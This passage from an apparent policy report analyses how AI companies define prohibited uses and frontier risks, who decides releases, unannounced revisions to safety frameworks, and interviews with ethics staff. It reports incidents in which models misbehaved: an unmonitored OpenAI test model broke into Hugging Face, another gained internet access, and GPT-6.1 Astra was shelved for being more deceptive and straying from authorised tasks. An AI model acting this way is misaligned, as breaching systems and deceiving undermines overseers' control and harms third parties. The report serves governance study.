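The total of 314 depends heavily on how the researchers counted. For discrimination, they paired every discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race, age and caste, which gave 60 categories. For privacy, they paired every type of violation with every type of sensitive data, which gave 72. These pairings make up 132 of the 314 categories, or 42%. They may help a tester remember to check health data as well as location data, but the researchers point out that companies don't normally deal with each pairing separately.

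The sample also favours companies that write detailed rules. The researchers left out Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and the Chinese start-up 01.AI because their restrictions were too general to add any categories. The comparison therefore can't show how vague the industry's policies are overall.

The companies in the sample agreed much more on broad headings than on details. Every policy covered privacy violations, harassment and crime. But the researchers divided harassment into 11 kinds, including threats, humiliation and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company named more than six. A regulator who saw only that every company prohibits harassment could overestimate how much they agree.

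Some differences between policies reflect what a company sells. Stability AI, which makes image generators, was the only developer to prohibit non-consensual nudity explicitly. Other differences follow national law. Only the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu prohibited content that disrupts social order, and their policies covered more than 90% of the risk categories in China's rules for generative AI. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI had some of the broadest policies. The researchers warn against treating breadth as a measure of safety, because a ban on "subverting state power" amounts to censorship.

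China's example suggests that a government can put its own definitions of harm into companies' lists, contrary to what symbolic compliance would predict. Elsewhere, company policies went further than the law. The researchers found that the binding requirements of the EU's AI Act covered only seven of the 45 headings, so regulators could borrow companies' definitions for the other 38.

No company prohibited uses that disempower workers, even though a White House order of October 2023, since revoked, warned about workplace surveillance and worse jobs. Weidinger and colleagues had listed lower job quality as a risk two years earlier. We would expect this gap if companies neglect profitable harms, because saving labour is much of what they sell. But the gap may also have a more innocent explanation, since few suppliers would forbid their customers to reorganise work in legal ways.

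Parts of the comparison are already out of date. The current policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit non-consensual intimate images by name. Anthropic now requires a qualified person to review a model's recommendation before an employer uses it to change someone's pay or shifts. OpenAI forbids customers from inferring employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Neither company treats job loss as a prohibited harm.

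### Political persuasion in three current policies

Companies that agree AI might damage democracy can still disagree about what to forbid. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and lobbying, even when the message is honest. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise polls or draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to decide which voters should get which message or to write individualised messages for distribution, even if a human checks each one. OpenAI says it imposes these limits to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

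Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) barred customers from promoting any candidate, party, issue or political position. The company relaxed this rule in 2025. According to its *Usage policy update* (2025), users had complained that the rule got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The company said it would now prohibit deceptive or disruptive uses and those involving "voter and campaign targeting".

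Its current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. It bars fake personas, hidden sponsors, false claims about candidates, and automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin. The policy no longer mentions voter targeting, although its privacy and tracking rules would still prohibit some forms of it.

Google's policy covers politics the least. It bars misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes" that are meant to deceive, and has general rules against impersonation and fraud.

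Three invented requests illustrate the differences. In these examples, the emails are truthful, labelled as written by AI, and sent only to people who have agreed to receive them.

| Policy | Draft a candidate's speech | Write 10,000 personalised campaign emails | Fake a celebrity's endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Anthropic, current | Not barred | Not barred | Barred |
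| OpenAI, current | Not barred | Barred | Barred |
| Google, current | Not barred | Not barred | Barred |

All the policies treat deception as a harm. Only OpenAI's policy also treats mass persuasion as a harm when the messages are true. If personalised messages from a model are unusually persuasive, a ban on deception alone would not address the problem. But OpenAI's rule also stops a small campaign from using a cheap way to reach voters with honest arguments.

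The definitions also differ in how easily staff can enforce them. Google's rule depends on whether a user means to deceive, which is much harder for a program to detect than one account producing thousands of campaign emails. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for violations of its election rules and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. None of the three policies shows how often enforcement misses a violation or blocks a legitimate request.

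All three companies can also make exceptions to their published prohibitions. OpenAI may exempt particular partners from some restrictions, and Anthropic may adapt its rules in contracts with governments. Google may allow a prohibited use if the benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harm.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work for the American military. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

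Google removed that section in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the revision on the company's blog. They wrote that AI had become a widespread, general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it as geopolitics grew more complex. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. The new principles commit Google to human oversight, due diligence, and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

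Human Rights Watch criticized Google for abandoning its self-imposed limits and saw the change as proof that voluntary principles can't replace binding law. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, said removing the limits erased the work of many people inside and outside the company. She expected Google to work on technology that could kill people.

In Google's defense, the old pledge was never a complete ban on military work. It covered technology whose principal purpose was to injure people, and Google said in 2018 that it would continue working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. The phrase "internationally accepted norms" also left room for argument about surveillance.

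Still, the revision changed how Google employees could object to a project. Under the 2018 text, an employee could say that the company had promised not to build a proposed weapon. Under the 2025 text, Google weighs likely benefits against foreseeable risks, so the decision depends much more on who weighs them. Google still forbids its customers to track or monitor people without their consent, but its usage policy does not mention weapons.

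### What the documents leave out

Published policies are good evidence of what a company prohibits on a given date, but much weaker evidence of how the company decided what to prohibit, even when it explains a change.

OpenAI rewrote its usage policies in January 2024 and said in its changelog that the update made them clearer and added guidance for specific services. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, which compared the old and new texts line by line, found that the company had also dropped its military and warfare category. The researchers suggested this might reflect a change of focus or of legal strategy. The current policies prohibit weapons development and require OpenAI's approval for national security work.

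Google's case is similar. An earlier version of its policy prohibited content with "unfair or adverse impacts on people", especially in connection with protected characteristics, but the current version omits that line. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google said that the rewrite simplified the language and introduced no new policies. The company may have thought that other clauses already covered unfair impacts, or decided that the line was too broad to enforce; both explanations fit the two texts.

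OpenAI's changelog also records a change in who applied the rules. Until late 2022, developers had to register their applications with the company and, for a time, wait for approval before release. In October 2022 OpenAI dropped the wait, and in November it dropped registration and said it would monitor for violations instead. This moved the main check from before a product's release to afterwards, a change that the lists of prohibited uses don't show.

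Anthropic explains its 2025 change on political content more fully than most companies explain theirs. It gives the old reason for the ban, the complaints from users and the new approach. But it doesn't say who in the company proposed the change, whether anyone opposed it, or what evidence persuaded those who approved it. Anthropic's current policy also prohibits "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its own models, which the 2024 version did not mention. The policy gives no reason for this rule. Researchers who study whether AI systems can suffer might have asked for it, or staff might have worried about how such behaviour affects users.

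Commercial interests can be just as hard to separate from safety. OpenAI's current policies forbid customers to use its models' outputs to train substitutes for its products. The company's stated reason is that such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That risk is real, but it would apply to any capable model trained on the outputs, and the rule covers only models meant to replace OpenAI's. Readers can't tell from the published text whether a safety researcher, a lawyer or a sales executive proposed the rule.

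## Who decides under frontier safety frameworks, and how their risk lists changed

Unlike a usage policy, which restricts a company's customers, a frontier safety framework restricts the company itself, so it has to specify who in the company can decide that a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most of the harms in research taxonomies, such as stereotyping or bad medical advice, would fall far below that threshold in any single case.

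### Who assesses, advises and decides

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff run automated tests before a release and write up the results in a capabilities report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then judges whether the model has crossed the "High" or "Critical" threshold. A model is High if it would significantly increase an existing risk, for example by helping someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it would create a new kind of threat. If the model has crossed either threshold, staff write a second report, on safeguards. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them, and the chief executive then decides.

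The group depends heavily on the person it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can also act without waiting for the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group has more influence early in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to disaster, and in doubtful cases it decides whether the framework applies to a model. If it decides the framework does not apply, nobody has to write either report.

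Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes tests in much more detail than it describes who makes decisions. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release to see how close it is to a "critical capability level", the point at which, without safeguards, it could contribute to severe harm. If the model has reached that level, staff add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The release then needs approval from "the appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these frameworks change, an earlier version named three councils.

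Frontier Risk noted in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the April 2026 revision added a section on governance. In its three sentences, Google states that it has clearly allocated responsibility for assessing and reducing risks, but does not say to whom. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that ninety specialists who assess Gemini, Google's main family of models, were due to move in September 2026 from Google DeepMind to the unit that handles public policy and government relations.

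| Question | OpenAI (April 2025 text) | Google (April 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | Staff write the reports and the Safety Advisory Group judges them | Not stated, though Google may involve internal and external experts |
| Who advises? | The Safety Advisory Group, which may ask for outside opinions | No named body, only "legal, compliance, and safety reviews" |
| Who decides on release? | The chief executive or a designated deputy | "The appropriate governance function"; membership not stated |
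| Who can overrule the decision? | The board | Not stated |
| Who may change the list of risks? | The chief executive or deputy, after the group's recommendation | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes; final approval not stated |

Anthropic spread these powers more widely in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether safeguards were adequate, and told the board before going ahead. Only the board could approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Adding a new risk for Anthropic to track therefore required the board's approval, whereas at OpenAI the chief executive's agreement is enough unless the board intervenes.

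*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published by late 2025 on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

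Governance had the widest gap between the median score, 20%, and the 75% that a company would earn by combining the best practices of all twelve. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The researchers also found it unclear who had the final say or a veto over major steps such as pausing development. Companies earn these scores for writing commitments down, whether or not they keep them. The scores also predate the current Anthropic and Google frameworks.

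### Persuasion leaves one list and joins another

In 2025 OpenAI and Google reached opposite conclusions about whether a model's power to change people's minds belongs on a list of catastrophic risks. OpenAI had tracked persuasion since the first version of its framework. The April 2025 version removed it and kept three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI also introduced five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it:

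- Plausible: there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can follow the capability closely.
- Severe: the harm would reach OpenAI's threshold of deaths, injuries or economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

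OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria and pointed to its definition of severe harm, but did not apply the five one by one. The last criterion looks like the hardest for persuasion to meet, because propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. The company said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the change, that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

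Google added "harmful manipulation" five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defined it as the ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, to a degree that would reasonably lead to severe harm, and presented the category as a practical use of Google's research on how generative AI manipulates people. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had developed new tests for this ability, some with human participants. Google gave less of an argument for why manipulation could cause harm on that scale.

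The two companies agree on a good deal. Google notes in its framework that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. It concludes that expensive protection against theft of the model would slow innovation too much to be justified. OpenAI made a similar point about society's role when it argued for dropping the category. They therefore disagree mostly about what a list of catastrophic risks is for. OpenAI reserves its list for harms that leave no time to react, while Google is willing to list a slower harm and attach lighter requirements to it.

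To see the practical difference, suppose both companies train a model that can persuade undecided voters far more often than a human campaigner can.

Google's developers must test a model for manipulation before its first release. If the model has reached the critical level, they must add safeguards, such as monitoring accounts for misuse, and test whether users can get around them. They then write a safety case and wait for approval. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't require tests for persuasion or set a threshold for it, so the Safety Advisory Group would have nothing to review on persuasion. OpenAI could still hold the model back for other reasons. If it released the model, it would rely on its ban on campaigning and on investigators who look for violations after release.

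Google's rule is stricter but leaves much to judgement. Google calls the level "exploratory" and says it may change substantially. When assessing the remaining risk, the company may also consider whether competitors already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The category covers people who misuse a model to manipulate others, so a chatbot that manipulated its own users into talking longer, with no malicious person involved, would fit it poorly.

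OpenAI still lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document on legal requirements that it published in May 2026. The Preparedness Framework, which defines OpenAI's own approach, does not list it. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework may use a different definition of catastrophic risk. Neither company's safety framework records who proposed the 2025 changes or whether anyone objected.

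### Changes that companies do not announce

OpenAI at least announced that it had dropped persuasion from its risk list. To measure how often companies change a commitment without telling readers, Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that was still retrievable, along with the companies' own descriptions of each revision. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, counting statements that ranged from "we must" to "we may". A change is material if it affects the commitment's scope, its threshold, who acts, how firmly the company binds itself, what it discloses, or what happens as a result.

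For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's own account alone, such as a changelog or blog post. A change is announced if the reader would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance. It is silent if the account does not point to it at all. The silent revision rate has two forms:

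Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Google's September 2025 revision, which added harmful manipulation to its risk list, made 32 material changes. Google announced eight, partly announced 11 and did not announce 13. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 75% (24 of 32). The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 41% (13 of 32). Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the revision removed the numerical example from one level. That level had covered models that substantially accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The new text refers only to "historical rates".

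| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |

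Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account of the changes, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. About a third of the changes fell between the two because the company had pointed readers to roughly the right part of the document without saying what had changed there. The other four pairs are all from xAI and have no rate because xAI published no account of its changes.

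OpenAI's changelog for its 2025 Preparedness Framework had only twelve items for 42 material changes. It omitted that OpenAI had replaced a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. At the time, the blogger thezvi warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the changelog was incomplete. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the new version clearly better overall, but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI generally didn't say how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked.

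Longer explanations did little to reduce omissions. Omissions fell more consistently with the number of separate changes a company listed than with the length of its explanation, although eight pairs are too few to be sure. The most reliable format was a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines.

Zhu also found that 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That share counts changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings; without them, it is 70%. It also excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, a little under half of all material changes were weakenings, removals or moves. Companies mostly loosened their existing commitments, but the frameworks as a whole did not necessarily become weaker.

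Weakenings were also more often silent than strengthenings (70% against 52% under the strict standard), and this held in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, because a division of labour would not explain why bad news in particular is left out. But the difference could also arise without anyone trying to hide anything, because the people who write changelogs may be proud of what they have added.

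The study's main weakness is that no second person checked the coding. Zhu wrote the rules, and an AI system from Anthropic's Claude family helped with the first pass through all 710 rows. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually, accepted most of the rest after a spot check, and later re-examined 249 rows on which repeat runs of the model disagreed. Most corrections to how openly a company announced a change moved it from silent to partly announced. These corrections lower the lenient rate but don't affect the strict rate, which counts both silent and partly announced changes.

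Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material. Their agreement on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent scored about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether a change was announced or partly announced. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against 58% under Zhu's coding, so the broad finding held when the coder changed. But all of these coders came from one of the companies under study. Zhu has released the data and instructions, so other people can repeat the work by hand.

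### Anthropic's version 3

Anthropic's February 2026 revision had more material changes than any other in Zhu's data. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3 removed that commitment and separated what Anthropic promises to do from what it recommends to the industry.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It also thought that no company could provide some of the safeguards for very capable models alone. Zhu found that Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its pause commitments. Critics were unconvinced, and in November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the decision to drop the commitments.

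The two sides disagree about what a promise to pause is meant to achieve. Anthropic is concerned that if rivals ignored a pause, it would mainly make the more careful company lose its place at the frontier. But a company is most tempted to cut corners when its rivals are moving fastest, which is also when a promise that depends on their behaviour offers the least protection. Anthropic's change also brought it closer to its competitors. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI must then say so publicly, stay more protective than that developer, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warned that if several companies measure risk relative to one another, all their standards could slip.

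The debate about pauses may have distracted readers from the rest of the document. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one. Of the 86 material changes, 58 were silent under the strict standard and 27 under the lenient one. For example, Anthropic's account did not mention that the company had dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Staff could have used that list to add new categories of risk before anyone had agreed on a threshold for them. The next revision, to version 3.1, was much smaller, and its redline showed all five material changes.

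### OpenAI's new procedures in 2026

The hardest case for OpenAI's framework came in August 2026. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls. One example is a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

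On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. It did not stop developing the model altogether. That may have been consistent with the framework, even though its rule uses the word "halt", because OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical and could decide for itself which safeguards would be enough.

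Meanwhile, during testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the break-in and the Astra results had underscored the growing risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a serious problem for any framework that bases its precautions on a prior estimate of the danger, because staff who underestimate a model may also switch off the monitoring that would have corrected them.

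OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and put its largest training run on hold. It also began requiring a new form of monitoring during reinforcement learning for its most capable models. Automated classifiers check everything a model writes and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin reported that this takes about 20% more computing power. Committing that much computing power on an ongoing basis is better evidence of a change in practice than new policy text.

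Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI was therefore still revising its rules for that level when Astra reached it.

The autumn changes extended safety checks well beyond the launch review. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases of the kind used in aviation. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

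In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for research, use by staff, and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Under these procedures, the company treats a model as a possible source of harm during training, whereas most of the 2025 framework's requirements applied at release.

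### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some of the best evidence that a company's internal standards can stop a launch. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. No law forbade the release, and giving up a planned launch is costly. If OpenAI's safety work were only ethics washing, the company would probably have gone ahead.

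However, OpenAI made the decision under outside pressure. It came within weeks of the announcements about Hugging Face and Astra, when another failure would have been especially damaging. OpenAI had both reputational and safety reasons for its choice, so the case doesn't show what it would do if the two conflicted.

Outsiders also cannot see how OpenAI made the decision. The company has not published the standard the model failed to meet or how far short it fell. The 2025 framework does not supply one, because deception was not a tracked category with its own threshold for release. It is also not public whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the decision, whether the chief executive made it personally, or whether anyone argued for releasing the model. A researcher's objection may have decided the outcome, or it may have mattered only because a senior executive already agreed.

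Google made a less drastic choice at about the same time. It gave only a limited group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In October it published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers Google's assessment of the model under the framework and tests by independent outsiders. A restricted release usually leaves a public record, because the company has to explain who may use the model and why. A company that shelves a model can say much less, or nothing at all if nobody outside expected the model.

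OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders would need the test results for both models, and the standard each had to meet, to tell whether the company fixed the problems or changed the standard.

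## What ethics and safety staff say in interviews

Companies rarely disclose who argued for or against a decision such as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Interviews are one of the few public sources on how these arguments usually go, because interviewers can promise anonymity and ask about ordinary work as well as scandals.

In separate studies, Metcalf, Ali, Ahlawat and their colleagues mainly interviewed people who worked on ethics at technology companies. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with a wider mix of people, including lawyers, engineers and sales staff. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is based on interviews with people in China who did red teaming or worked close to it. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit with many corporate members,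 collects companies' descriptions of their own procedures.

| Study | Who took part | When | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 staff | Published 2019 | Ethics work tends to take on the industry's own beliefs |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organisations, 21 of them in the US | Late 2019 | Most companies act only under outside pressure and rely on individuals |
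| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, four of whom did not focus on responsible AI | Published June 2023 | Launches, metrics and reorganisations get in the way |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 people at eight companies, all in the US | February to July 2023 | Harms get attention as legal risks or product faults |
| Berrick | More than 60 companies | 2024 | Companies have no common route for escalating a risky project |
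| Ren and colleagues | 17 people in China, ten of them at technology companies | Published November 2025 | Testing comes late, and often follows lists that other people wrote |

Confidentiality agreements kept many people from talking to Ali and colleagues, and those who do agree to interviews may be unusually frustrated with their employers. In four of the studies, researchers also asked participants to recommend others, so some samples may contain friends who see their company the same way. Berrick's participants may instead be unusually positive about their employers, because many belonged to the Forum and the senior privacy staff among them may have been describing procedures they run themselves.

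Few executives took part, so the studies mostly record one side of each dispute. One exception, a director at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team. He argued that a small team could not audit every product, that each product team had its own standards, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

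The four studies of ethics staff also predate OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, issued in December 2023, and later reorganisations at several companies. They are better evidence of how people inside a large technology company argue about harm than of who has what power at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic today.

### Three beliefs of the industry

Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics staff worked within three beliefs common in the technology industry, and often shared them.

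Meritocracy, in this setting, is the belief that success reflects ability and that people who are good at building technology can also handle its ethical problems. Some participants described engineers as best placed to judge whether a hypothetical harm was realistic. Engineers may well know whether a model can produce a certain output, but this arrangement also lets them dismiss a harm as unrealistic when the answer depends on how people will use the product, which they may know little about.

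Technological solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical solutions, encourages staff to look for the right checklist or toolkit. A management consultant told Metcalf and colleagues that a company would have no issue with its AI if it had curated its data, checked for fairness and corrected harmful bias. On this view, a harm is a product defect, so the remedy is a better product. Several people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed disagreed, and described cases where the feature should not use AI at all.

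Market fundamentalism is the view that ethics staff can ask only for what the market allows. A senior leader in a research division told Metcalf and colleagues that staff would ignore a process that slowed them down without adding value, because nothing obliged them to follow it. An executive worried about losing ground to competitors by following rules that did not yet exist. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

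Seventeen interviews can't show how common these beliefs are, or whether they influence decisions more than budgets do. However, later studies found behaviour that fits them. Rakova and colleagues heard that some leaders expected "magic", an easy fix for a problem that might not have one.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Launch dates cause trouble for ethics staff partly because product teams ask for advice so late. Ali and colleagues heard that teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when a serious objection could mean starting again. People who joined a project at the design stage had better experiences because their suggestions could still change its direction. But ethics staff can't always join early. A product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that their team tried to track upcoming releases, but that product teams sometimes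 kept the dates secret.

Some product teams assumed that any fairness work would hurt the metrics their companies judged them by, or make their models less accurate. A trust and safety worker who often heard this concern told Ali and colleagues that this didn't happen in practice.

The same metrics make it hard for people to get credit for ethics work. Eleven of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs. One participant said that many volunteers on their team did not know how to describe the work in their performance reviews. In several companies, volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to go into use, and only their results persuaded the companies to create full-time teams.

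When companies reorganise, staff lose knowledge and working relationships. An intern told Ali and colleagues that he had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. According to the theory of institutional entrepreneurship, a new category of harm will fade if its champion leaves too early. Frequent reorganisations could have the same effect even if the champion stays, because the colleagues who had agreed to help now work elsewhere.

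Some product managers don't know that their company has an ethics team. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a team for responsible AI or AI ethics at their company. Six people are far too few to generalise from.

### Who has authority

Ethics staff have much more say over identifying and measuring a harm than over what the company does about it. Of the 26 people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, 11 mentioned frameworks such as harm taxonomies and risk assessment guidelines. Their teams used these to rank products by how worrying they were, so that a few people could decide which ones to examine first. Some staff also built shared classifiers and blocklists, which made it easier to enforce policies that legal and policy departments had already set.

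Fixing a harm might threaten a product team's goals, though measuring it rarely does. One team added a fairness measure to the system its company used to test product changes, but getting anyone to act on the results was a separate problem. An applied scientist who joined a high-priority project three months before its launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

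Some ethics staff think that product managers should have the final say. Ahlawat and colleagues cite nine participants who saw their main contribution as good analysis and did not think they had the background to decide on trade-offs or a product's direction. One of them, the applied scientist, was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable.

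Several people told Rakova and colleagues that co-workers listened to their concerns because they were senior. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had noticed ethical problems but struggled to get the team and managers to discuss them, and said that more senior people made the decisions. A harm that a junior employee notices may need a senior sponsor before anyone considers adding it to a list of harms.

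Some companies had given reviewers formal authority. A small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described compulsory impact assessments at the start of a project. If an assessment classed the product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve it. Ahlawat and colleagues found companies that had several checkpoints before release and required specific people to approve each stage. Senior leaders there appeared to read the documents closely, and sometimes questioned whether a team had picked only its best results.

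By 2024 several companies in Berrick's sample had committees of staff from areas such as law, security, ethics, policy and privacy. Senior figures, possibly including the chief executive, could decide whether a high-risk project went ahead. Formal review may have become more common after 2019, but the studies sampled different companies, so they can't establish a trend.

A committee sees only the projects that someone has classed as risky enough. Companies judge this against their "risk appetite", the amount of risk they are willing to accept. Berrick found no agreement about who sets it. Some companies named the board, others the risk management team or the general counsel's office, and others said that several teams set it together. Risk appetite can also vary by subject. One company had no tolerance for cybersecurity risks but was more willing to accept the risks of lending to teenagers.

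Whoever sets the risk appetite also has to decide whose losses count. Policymakers usually describe impact assessments as protection for individuals and society, but many companies told Berrick that they also used them to find risks to the business, such as leaks of intellectual property. A common formula multiplies the likelihood of a harm by its severity. In a hypothetical example, a company scores each from 1 to 5 and sends any risk with a product above 9 to a senior committee. The risk that its chatbot might leak trade secrets has a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 5, so it goes to the committee with a score of 10. The risk that users might become dependent on the chatbot has a likelihood of 4, so it goes to the committee only if the company rates its severity at 3 or higher.

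The same list of harms and the same formula could produce different results, depending on how the company defines severity. If severity means damage to the company, dependence might score 1 for severity and 4 overall, so the committee would discuss only the leak. If it means damage to users, dependence might score 4 for severity and 16 overall, well above the limit.

### Getting by without a veto

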